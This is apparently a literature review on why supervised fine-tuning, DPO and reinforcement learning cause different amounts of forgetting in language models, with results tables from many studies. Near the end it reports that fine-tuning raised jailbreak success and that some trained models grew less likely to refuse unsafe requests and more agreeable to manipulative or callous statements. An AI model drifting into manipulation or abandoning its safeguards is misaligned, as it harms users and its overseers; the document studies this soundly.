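*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, on seven question-answering datasets, one after another. With SFT, accuracy on each task ended an average of 10.4 points below its peak. With GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, it ended 2.3 points below. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, the model scored 47.5% before training, 30.6% after SFT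 and 48.3% after GRPO.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer i an advantage, which compares its reward r_i with the group's mean r̄ and standard deviation σ_r:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no answer differs from the average, so the question produces no update.

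Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's low forgetting to these skipped updates. SFT trains the model towards the given answer even when the question is far beyond its ability. They also argue that SFT keeps updating the model on questions it has already mastered, but this argument is weaker because SFT's updates also shrink once an answer is likely. They ruled out GRPO's usual KL penalty as the explanation. Removing it lowered average final accuracy only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable and needed several restarts.

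Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the difference in forgetting to the loss. SFT ran at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times GRPO's 10⁻⁶. SFT also learned much more on some of the tasks. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, it raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO reached only 41.3%. Either feature could explain why GRPO forgot less, since a model that changes less usually forgets less, whatever the loss.

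### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and GRPO at equal accuracy on the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models under different settings and measured how well each retained its old abilities on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks. For each method, they then plotted the best retention available at each level of new-task accuracy. GRPO models kept nearly all of their old abilities as they learned, while SFT models lost more the more they learned, most sharply in mathematics.

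Shenfeld and colleagues then searched for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best candidate was the KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts from the new task τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\right].$$

Computing it needs no data from the old tasks, which is convenient because nobody can list everything a language model was able to do.

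Training hundreds of language models to convergence would have taken too much compute, so the main test used a small image classifier. It first learned to label handwritten digits and items of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so "2" or "8" would do for a picture of a 4. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and tested it on clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, and SFT and GRPO runs fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the fit on KL divergence was looser, explaining 71% of the variance.

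The parity task also shows why two equally accurate models can lie at very different distances from the original. Suppose that the original network, shown an even digit, gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each of the five odd labels 2%. Dropping the odd labels and rescaling gives every even label 20%. This is the closest perfectly accurate distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.11 from it to the original. A dataset that labels every even digit "0" is just as accurate, but the distribution it teaches has a divergence of 1.71. (Both figures run from the new distribution to the old, because the other direction is infinite once any label's probability reaches zero.)

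Keeping only the correct answers among a model's own samples is equivalent to dropping the wrong answers from its distribution and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the accurate distribution closest to the starting model's, among those the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those conditions, so the theorem supports the observed pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

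They also ran a direct test called oracle SFT. They computed the closest accurate distribution for every digit picture, drew labels from it and trained the network on them with ordinary SFT. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. This shows that imitation doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and that a model can retain old skills without training on wrong answers. But the test used a small classifier with ten labels. For a language model, nobody can list all the correct answers to a question, let alone compute the closest distribution over them.

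### Wrong answers or the model's own answers?

Shenfeld and colleagues interpret Lai and colleagues' explanation as a claim about negative examples, the wrong answers that training makes less likely. The June 2026 version of Lai and colleagues' paper instead bases its explanation on skipped updates. Negative examples are still worth testing separately, because they are the feature DPO shares with GRPO.

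Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the current model's own answers and uses incorrect answers as well as correct ones. The test added two methods that each have only one of these differences from SFT. 1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones, so it is SFT on constantly refreshed data. SimPO, the preference loss without a reference model, used the SFT examples as chosen answers and another model's mistakes as rejected answers.

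| Method | Answers come from the current model | Trains on wrong answers | Forgetting on the chemistry task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Yes | No | Low, much like GRPO |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High, much like SFT |
| SFT | No | No | High |

Forgetting varied with the source of the answers, and the negative examples made little difference. However, the comparison covers only one task, one model and negative examples that the model did not generate itself. A repair would normally use the damaged model's own mistakes as rejected answers. Lowering the probability of mistakes that a model would rarely make can have harmful side effects, as the squeezing effect shows.

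In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their new tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), IFEval (instructions about the form of an answer) and Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). When Llama-3.1-8B learned MMLU by SFT on a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost 38.5 on the other tasks. It gained 8.6 points with REINFORCE, which had no negative examples because wrong answers earned a reward of 0, and 14.6 with GRPO. Neither method lowered its scores on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval.

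On Countdown, the same model gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO. This small gain may explain why the model forgot little with REINFORCE.

More surprisingly, a model can still forget when it trains on its own answers if they were all written before training. In a condition called Self-SFT, the original model answered all the training questions, then trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on a fixed set of its correct answers. After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after SFT on the larger model's answers. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

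Self-SFT also leaves out every question the original model never answered correctly, so it avoids the out-of-reach examples that Lai and colleagues blame for forgetting. Skipping them evidently isn't enough to prevent it.

These results weaken the case that KL divergence universally predicts forgetting. In the Llama-3.2-1B runs on MMLU, Self-SFT caused more forgetting despite its smaller KL divergence (39.3 against 48.4). Across the runs that Chen and colleagues compared, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Pooling the runs may understate the relation, because the divergences ranged from below 1 on some tasks to over 1,000 on Countdown. Even so, developers should test directly for forgetting.

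### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues use the two directions of KL divergence to explain why training on a model's own answers would protect what it already knows. SFT minimizes the divergence from the target distribution to the model (forward KL), while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence from the model to the target (reverse KL).

Minimizing forward KL spreads the model's probability over everything in the target. Reverse KL is large when the model often produces outputs that are rare under the target, so it can stay low if the model concentrates on one peak, or mode, of the target and gives the others little or no probability. On this textbook account, SFT should preserve more of the model's earlier behaviour because it minimizes forward KL.

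A simulation shows when the expectation fails. It represents old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves on a line, centred at −3 and 3.5. A model with a single bell curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL (SFT) and 0.70 under reverse KL. SFT therefore forgot slightly less, as expected.

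The result reversed when the model had two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a spare one between the old knowledge and the new task. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the other almost where it was. Forward KL also took probability away from the old peak, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. Language models can produce many different kinds of answer, so the model with two peaks is probably the better analogy.

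The simulation has limits as an explanation. Forward KL learned the new task only at a learning rate of 0.15. At 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL, it did not learn the task in the time allowed. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new task lay farther from the spare peak. On-policy training is therefore likely to protect old behaviour best when the model can already do something close to what developers want.

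Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) offers some evidence that the direction of the divergence is not what matters most. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed it for developers who have example answers but no reward. The same model serves as teacher and student. As teacher, it receives the question together with an example answer. As student, it receives only the question and writes its own answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Written for one question x with example c, the loss in the paper is

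$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\bigr).$$

SDFT's objective is reverse KL, but the researchers found that forward KL, computed token by token on the student's own answers, worked best in practice. SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot less, so low forgetting doesn't require a reverse-KL loss at every token.

The teacher is useful because, with a relevant example in its prompt, it can do the new task in wording close to the original model's. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the example. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the example, against 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) supports the method with a theoretical model in which reasoning follows paths through a graph. In that model, self-distillation changes only a few points on the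 graph, while continued SFT drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero if they conflict with the new task.

### What a lower learning rate changes

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting came from the way researchers had tuned SFT. They returned to the tool-use task and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same examples with two settings. Reducing the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 64 to 16 lowered the tool-use score by 1.03 points, or one question on the 97-question test, and preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier ability.

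A batch is the group of examples that training averages over before each update. With the number of epochs fixed, a smaller batch means more updates, which gives a model with a low learning rate enough steps to learn the task.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. In each cell below, the first number is the change on the new task and the second is the average change on the other tasks, both in points.

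| Model and new task | SFT, higher rate and batch size | SFT, lower rate and batch size | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Both SFT columns used the same loss and the same source of answers, so neither factor can explain the difference between the columns. The gentler settings even improved learning on MMLU. GRPO still retained more than gentle SFT in the smaller model and learned more on IFEval in the larger one, but these gaps are a small fraction of those between the SFT columns.

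Joshi and colleagues took the higher rate for the 8B model, 5 × 10⁻⁵, from the released training script, but *Retaining by Doing* lists a rate ten times lower for that model. Chen and colleagues had also tried a smaller learning rate in one Self-SFT comparison. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy, even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, which may be why their models did better.

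In the comparison of SFT with SDFT, the settings for each method were chosen using the equally weighted sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. Nine categories of test, including code, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, measured the earlier abilities. All figures are in points.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: earlier ability lost | SDFT: gain | SDFT: earlier ability lost |
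|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Tuned SFT did about as well as SDFT on the first two tasks but not on the bar exam. Among bar exam runs that lost at most three points to forgetting, the best SFT run gained 7.3 points and the best SDFT run gained 18.5. SDFT also kept forgetting moderate over a wider range of learning rates, although its training used about 1.9 times the resources. On-policy data therefore still has an advantage after careful tuning, at least on a task where SFT can't learn much without forgetting.

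Choosing training settings by new-task accuracy alone can hide forgetting. On chemistry, the SFT settings with the best new-task score gained 2.2 points more than the balanced settings but lost 7.1 points more of earlier ability. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved revealed the forgetting. Multiple-choice benchmarks revealed little of it. At the highest learning rate, their scores fell by 3 to 8 points, while scores on tests that required a written response fell by 20 to 49. Refusals, hedges and corrections are all written responses, so a developer who checks only multiple-choice scores could easily miss damage to them.

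The learning rate can't fully explain why GRPO forgot less than SFT in *RL's Razor*. The SFT runs used rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128, including the gentle combination that worked for Joshi and colleagues. The GRPO runs used overlapping rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. But 10⁻⁵ was the lowest SFT rate tested on language models, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

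### Unfamiliar answers need smaller steps

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested lower learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations and on matching products to shoppers' searches. A rate of 10⁻⁶ usually preserved general abilities much better than the rates common in earlier studies, such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the models learned the new task nearly as well.

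Their theory explains part of this. Suppose that training improves the model's fit to the new data by a fixed amount Δ, in steps of size λ. Under their assumptions, the loss of fit on the old data is at most

$$k_1\,\Delta+k_2\,\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so a low learning rate can reduce the guaranteed maximum without bringing it to zero. A related result gives the largest step that keeps the old data's loss of fit within a tolerance ε:

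$$\lambda_{\max}\propto\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

Here s is the average number of tokens per example that have very low probability under the model. If the examples contain four times as many such tokens, the safe step is half as large. In one experiment that fits this prediction, the product data contained only a short label, with no written reasoning, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well as 10⁻⁶.

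This links the source of the answers to the training settings. Text by people or other models usually contains more tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it would phrase the answer differently. A learning rate that is safe for a model's own answers may therefore be too high for answers from another source. That would explain why SDFT works across a wider range of learning rates than SFT, and why a low rate removes so much of SFT's apparent disadvantage. However, this explanation is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied the source of the answers while holding the number of low-probability tokens fixed.

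Lin and colleagues also tried giving unlikely tokens less weight in the SFT loss. On the medical task, averaged over three models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this raised general scores from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered medical accuracy from 53.4% to 50.1%. Unlikely tokens often contain the new information, so down-weighting them slows learning as well as forgetting.

A low learning rate limits improvement on the new task when a model has a lot to learn. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. Lowering the learning rate cut the average drop on four general benchmarks from 14.3 points to 0.7. But the model's win rate against the original model, with ties counting half, fell from 89.0% to 77.5%. FINCH, a method that adapts the learning rate to the loss during training, kept the win rate at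 90.0% with a benchmark drop of 2.4 points. Part of the trade-off therefore came from using a single low learning rate.

### What carries over to DPO

The imitation loss is the weakest of the three explanations. SFT caused little forgetting when the training data were oracle labels, regularly refreshed answers from the model itself, or another model's answers used with a suitable learning rate. Differences in training settings probably account for much of the large gap in forgetting that some studies found between SFT and reinforcement learning. On-policy data has a smaller benefit, which matters most when the new task is demanding or when nobody has tuned the settings for retention.

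What this means for a preference stage is less clear. Only one of these studies, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested DPO itself. It describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of preference pair for teaching the model to refuse unsafe requests. In both kinds, the SFT model wrote the rejected answer. A person wrote the chosen refusal in one kind, while in the other the SFT model wrote it after a system prompt told it to refuse.

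Training on human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, while training on self-generated refusals taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. Both runs used DPO, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues attribute the side effects to the high perplexity of the human-written refusals, meaning that the model assigned their wording a very low probability.

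Another possible explanation is that features shared by the chosen and rejected answers cancel out in DPO. When the model writes both, they share its usual style, and the clearest remaining difference is that one refuses. When a person writes the chosen answer, DPO also trains the model towards that person's style and away from its own. The report gives no refusal rates for the two versions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

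Razin and colleagues found that refusals fell even with self-generated pairs, so such pairs aren't safe in every case. Most of their pairs compared two refusals, while the Bilibili pairs compared a refusal with the SFT model's usual answer. A preference stage seems to need pairs whose responses are familiar to the model and differ clearly in the behaviour that developers want to change.

SimPO's poor result in *RL's Razor* is only indirect evidence about DPO. SimPO has no reference model, so its weight on a pair depends on how the model currently ranks the two answers. Pairs that the model already ranks well get little weight from the start of training, which isn't true of DPO. DPO might therefore cause more forgetting than SimPO on some data and less on other data.

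The learning rate also complicates comparisons with DPO. Li and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and DPO at 10⁻⁶, and Wang and colleagues, in their study of internal structure, used a rate 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO. If a model changes less during preference training than during SFT, the lower rate may be the reason. Separating the effect of the loss requires a matched comparison of SFT and DPO, such as the one in *CapTrack*.

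## Which method loses less of a model's other abilities, and does model size matter?

In the broadest direct comparison of the two methods, models lost far less of their other abilities with DPO than with SFT, and large models didn't reliably keep more of those abilities than small ones. DPO's advantage is less clear when the dataset is small, or when SFT gets as much extra training as DPO.

### How CapTrack measures forgetting

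Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, fine-tuned seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They adapted each model separately to law and to medicine, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. Several of the researchers work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research services, and the paper describes the legal data as a mixture developed for real industrial use.

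Most earlier studies measured forgetting with general-knowledge tests. Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model less useful, and they sort abilities into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge questions, reworded problems, mathematics in ten languages |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Whether it answers, how much it covers, how long its answers are |
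| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Valid output formats, tool use, keeping to instructions from an earlier turn |

The tests draw on 28 existing benchmarks. Each result is a percentage change from the original model's score, so a fall from 80 to 76 counts as −5%. The same four-point fall from 40 counts as −10%, which makes models with high starting scores look more stable. A language model scored 14 of the 52 measures, and using other judges changed the results by about one percentage point.

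After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a hard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed that fall.

### SFT and DPO with matched settings

In the main runs, SFT used 60,000 examples and DPO used 126,000 preference pairs, and SFT's learning rate was five times as high. Thede and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with the same number of training examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both methods. Average forgetting was 12.66% under SFT and 2.71% under DPO, which is close to the 2.43% for DPO in the main runs. This comparison is the best evidence that the learning rate alone doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

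Learning less doesn't seem to explain why DPO forgot less in the main legal runs. Scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose by an average of 4.3% across the seven models after DPO and 2.3% after SFT.

The medical results are more mixed. SFT beat DPO in all seven models on a test of whether they could tell if a passage describes a cause or only a correlation, and DPO made two of them worse than before training. But when a judge model compared each trained model's medical advice with the original model's, DPO won 69% to 89% of the comparisons and SFT only 9% to 42%. The preference pairs covered exactly this kind of advice, so each method did well on what its own data contained. These figures all come from the main runs, and they don't show how much each method learned in the matched run.

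The matched comparison also gave SFT and DPO the same amount of data, but from different collections of answers. SFT imitated answers from one collection while DPO compared pairs from another, so the source of the answers could explain part of the gap. Erfanian and colleagues avoided this problem in their code-completion tests by using the same chosen answers for both methods. SFT did far better than DPO in those tests, but they mainly measured performance on the trained task rather than forgetting.

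The low forgetting that Thede and colleagues report may also not be a result for plain DPO. They list a value of 0.2 for "RPO α" in their DPO runs, and in widely used training software, this setting adds an SFT term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss. The formula in the paper has no such term, but if the setting was active, they measured the low forgetting in DPO with a small amount of SFT added.

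Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, on three mid-sized models with about 41,000 legal examples. Average forgetting was about 4%, much closer to DPO's than to SFT's.

Thede and colleagues tested two gentler forms of SFT that might have closed the gap. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while model merging blends the fine-tuned weights with the originals. Both reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the legal gains. With LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ improved legal performance but increased forgetting. These results are less encouraging than what Joshi and colleagues found with gentler settings.

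The legal subject matter doesn't seem to be the main cause of the forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3, some abilities suffered less and others more. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture had similarly mixed effects.

These runs all used large datasets. The SFT set had 60,000 examples, half of them general, and the preference set had 126,000 pairs, about 60% of them general. We can't tell from these results how large the gap between SFT and DPO would be for a developer who fine-tunes a chat model on only 1,000 refusals.

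### Shorter answers and missed instructions

The models' default behaviour changed the most. The table shows the average change in each model family after SFT on the legal data.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to respond to an underspecified request | little change | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Covers the points in a reference answer | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
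| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Follows instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Some of these changes probably have the same cause. SFT trains a model to match the length and layout of its examples as well as their content, and a shorter answer has less room for the reference answer's content. The models' answers also became more uniform in length. Under DPO alone, verbosity fell by at most 6.7%. We would expect this if the chosen and rejected answers were similar in length, because features they share cancel out.

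In the headline average of 12.66%, shorter and plainer answers count as forgetting, although a busy lawyer might prefer them. But SFT also caused losses that are harder to explain as a change of style. After SFT, Gemma models lost 11.3% on knowledge and skills, mostly in mathematics and code. Llama models lost 8.2% on reasoning after SFT and only 1.2% after DPO.

The results on underspecified requests are also open to interpretation. Thede and colleagues took long prompts that ended with a question, removed the question by cutting off the last 100 tokens, and counted how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. A good reply would point out that the question is missing, so refusing isn't plainly worse than guessing what the user wanted. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that more refusals may suit a cautious application. The 54.9% fall in attempts to respond is good evidence that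 SFT changed Gemma's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it made the behaviour worse.

Applying DPO after SFT repaired much of this. In the Llama models, instruction following rose from 13.5% below its original level to 1.7% below, and coverage rose from 14.1% below to 4.8% above. Thede and colleagues warn that such a recovery can be superficial, since a model can also cover more points by padding its answers. The ability to keep track of instructions over several turns had fallen by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma, and it recovered only partly.

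DPO also did harm. Performance in other languages fell by about 9% after DPO alone, though SFT lowered it by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models. Qwen's tool use fell by 5.3% after DPO, mostly on tasks that needed several steps. Llama models also became 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. A low average loss can therefore hide a loss in the ability that a particular application needs.

### Does a larger model forget less?

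Early evidence suggested that larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, an early multilingual model, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text and writing a headline. The table shows how the models' scores changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

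| | 1.1B | 1.7B | 3B | 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 27.2% | 28.7% | 30.0% | 33.1% |
| Score after all five tasks | 23.8% | 24.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| Relative loss, averaged over the five stages | 9.5% | 10.7% | 14.6% | 18.4% |

The loss grows with model size, but all four models ended close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The largest lost most because it started furthest above that level. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' better starting scores may explain the trend. The small models could barely do the test before training, so it can't measure much about how well they retain knowledge.

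Their other results suggest that a model's earlier training matters at least as much as its size. LLaMA-7B lost 34.6% on the same measure, while Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of it, lost 18.1%. In the BLOOM family, the instruction-tuned version lost more than the original, 18.4% compared with 13.5%. These four models all have about 7 billion parameters, yet their losses vary more than those of the four BLOOMZ sizes. Luo and colleagues tested only SFT, so they couldn't compare it with DPO, and their learning rate was 20 times the one Thede and colleagues used for SFT.

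Thede and colleagues tested models of up to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting under SFT, DPO or the two in sequence. However, smaller models more often lost the ability to cite the right source. The drops in coverage and in attempts at underspecified requests also occurred mainly in the small and medium models.

However, the size groups contain different families. The small group has a Qwen and a Gemma model, the medium group has one from each family, and the large group has a Qwen and a Llama. Gemma had some of the worst losses, so its absence from the large group could explain part of the apparent protective effect of size. Each group also has at most one model per family, so a modest effect of size would be hard to detect.

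Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, used the same SFT and DPO recipe to teach Qwen models of three sizes to check their reasoning with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, produced about 14,300 worked attempts at logic and programming problems. SFT trained the models to imitate the successful attempts, and DPO then trained them to prefer those attempts to failed or poorly supported ones. The researchers tested each model on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, most of them unlike the training problems, and gave it four attempts at each.

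| | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in all four attempts, before training | 64.1% | 85.8% | 97.7% |
| After SFT | 89.2% | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| After SFT, then DPO | 91.7% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Already reliable problems that stayed reliable after SFT | 94.2% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| The same, after SFT and then DPO | 96.5% | 96.2% | 99.3% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring forgetting, because they count only problems that the original model solved in all four attempts. Models of every size retained more of these problems after DPO than after SFT. The 27B model no longer reliably solved about 130 of these 7,088 problems after SFT, and about 50 after DPO.

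Larger models also retained more, but some of the problems counted as lost had not been forgotten. The models sampled their answers at random, and a model that solves a problem 99% of the time will get all four attempts right in only 96% of tests. The small models had more problems that they solved inconsistently, so they would have lost more even without further training. Ganguly and colleagues don't report a repeat test of the original models, which would have measured this effect.

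SFT helped less as the starting model improved. It raised the share of problems solved in all four attempts by 25.1 points at 4B and 6.5 points at 9B, but lowered it by 0.6 points at 27B. A strong model can learn less from another model's solutions, and imitating them puts more of its existing ability at risk. DPO then added 2.5, 1.1 and 1.5 points respectively, so the 27B model ended above its starting level.

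DPO came after SFT here, so the DPO model had extra training. Ganguly and colleagues checked whether this mattered for the 4B model by continuing SFT with the same amount of computation as DPO. On five difficult benchmarks, the model with more SFT solved 44.0% of the problems in all four attempts, compared with 43.9% for DPO and 40.9% for the original SFT model. DPO was slightly better on single attempts, at 60.3% against 59.1%. At this size, longer training could therefore explain most of DPO's gain in reliability. They did not run this check at 27B, the only size at which SFT had done net harm for DPO to repair.

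All the tests used the solver, so they don't measure whether the models got worse at ordinary conversation or writing. They do suggest that a preference stage can preserve existing skills even when another model wrote both the chosen and rejected answers.

### Lost points without lost knowledge

A score can also collapse because a model no longer answers in the expected way. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, adapted two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion that uses about 3 billion for each token. They measured the average score on five groups of multiple-choice questions covering academic subjects, Hong Kong culture and the Cantonese language.

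| Stage | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.80 | 73.16 |

SFT damaged the two models in different ways. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without written reasoning. To preserve its ability to answer without reasoning, Cheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from a quarter of its 74,865 training examples. The model then left out its reasoning far more often than they had intended. When they sampled answers to about 61,000 prompts, 64.5% of the answers had no reasoning.

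After the 30B model was trained on the examples with their reasoning intact, 24.9% of its benchmark responses ran to the length limit, often because it had found the answer and then kept rechecking it. Its score on Hong Kong culture fell only from 70.2 to 69.1, which suggests that it retained much of the knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues designed the DPO stage to repair the reasoning. Each model wrote four answers to every prompt, and another language model scored them for qualities such as complete reasoning in Cantonese. The 8B model regained 10.19 of the 20.52 points it had lost and improved in all five groups of questions. The 30B model regained only 2.27 of the 12.46 points it had lost. Its MMLU score rose by 15.9 points as fewer responses reached the length limit, but its scores on the other four groups rose little or fell.

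The models also got worse at following the benchmark's instruction to reply with only the letter of the chosen option. Cheng and colleagues report, alongside the 30B results, that the share of replies that did so fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after it and 10% after DPO. After DPO, 29 of the 30B model's 84 answers to questions on Hong Kong law didn't begin with a letter, and its score on those questions fell from 89.3 to 77.4.

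The preference pairs explain this well. Cheng and colleagues required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one and gave no credit for following instructions, so DPO taught the models to write more. Because the benchmark checked for a letter at the start of each reply, the scores after DPO understate, by an unknown amount, the models' abilities.

The two models had different training examples and different faults, and Cheng and colleagues ran each stage only once per model, so the results don't establish that SFT harms small models more or that DPO helps them more. The larger model also recovered better after reinforcement learning, which brought it to within 1.2 points of its score before SFT.

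Their earlier experiments suggest another problem with comparing model sizes. When they continued pretraining on Cantonese text, the 30B model needed about half the learning rate of the 8B model. At the 8B model's rate, the 30B model's benchmark average fell below its starting point. Thede and colleagues used one learning rate per method for all sizes, which may therefore have degraded some models more than others.

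### Small and large training budgets

The amount of training can change which loss looks safest. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on datasets of 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, using five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Even the largest dataset is small. Thede and colleagues used 60,000 examples for SFT, and 800,000 tokens spread over that many examples would be about 13 tokens each.

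The training tasks were harmless and covered mathematics, engineering, cybersecurity and law. After training, the researchers tried five jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and measured how often they worked. The training objectives included SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. They also included inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour so that the model learns to associate that behaviour with the request.

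With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objective made little difference to how vulnerable the models were. From about 200,000 tokens, vulnerability for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics rose most under SFT and DPO, and least under ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO was only slightly safer than inoculation prompting, with jailbreaks succeeding 8.7% of the time compared with 9.3%. But the ORPO model solved far fewer mathematics problems, 60.0% compared with 73.5%.

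The models' answers to personality questions showed a similar pattern. Models trained on 400,000 tokens or more with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements that express narcissism, manipulativeness or callousness. Vennemeyer and colleagues found no statistically significant change under ORPO or the KL penalty.

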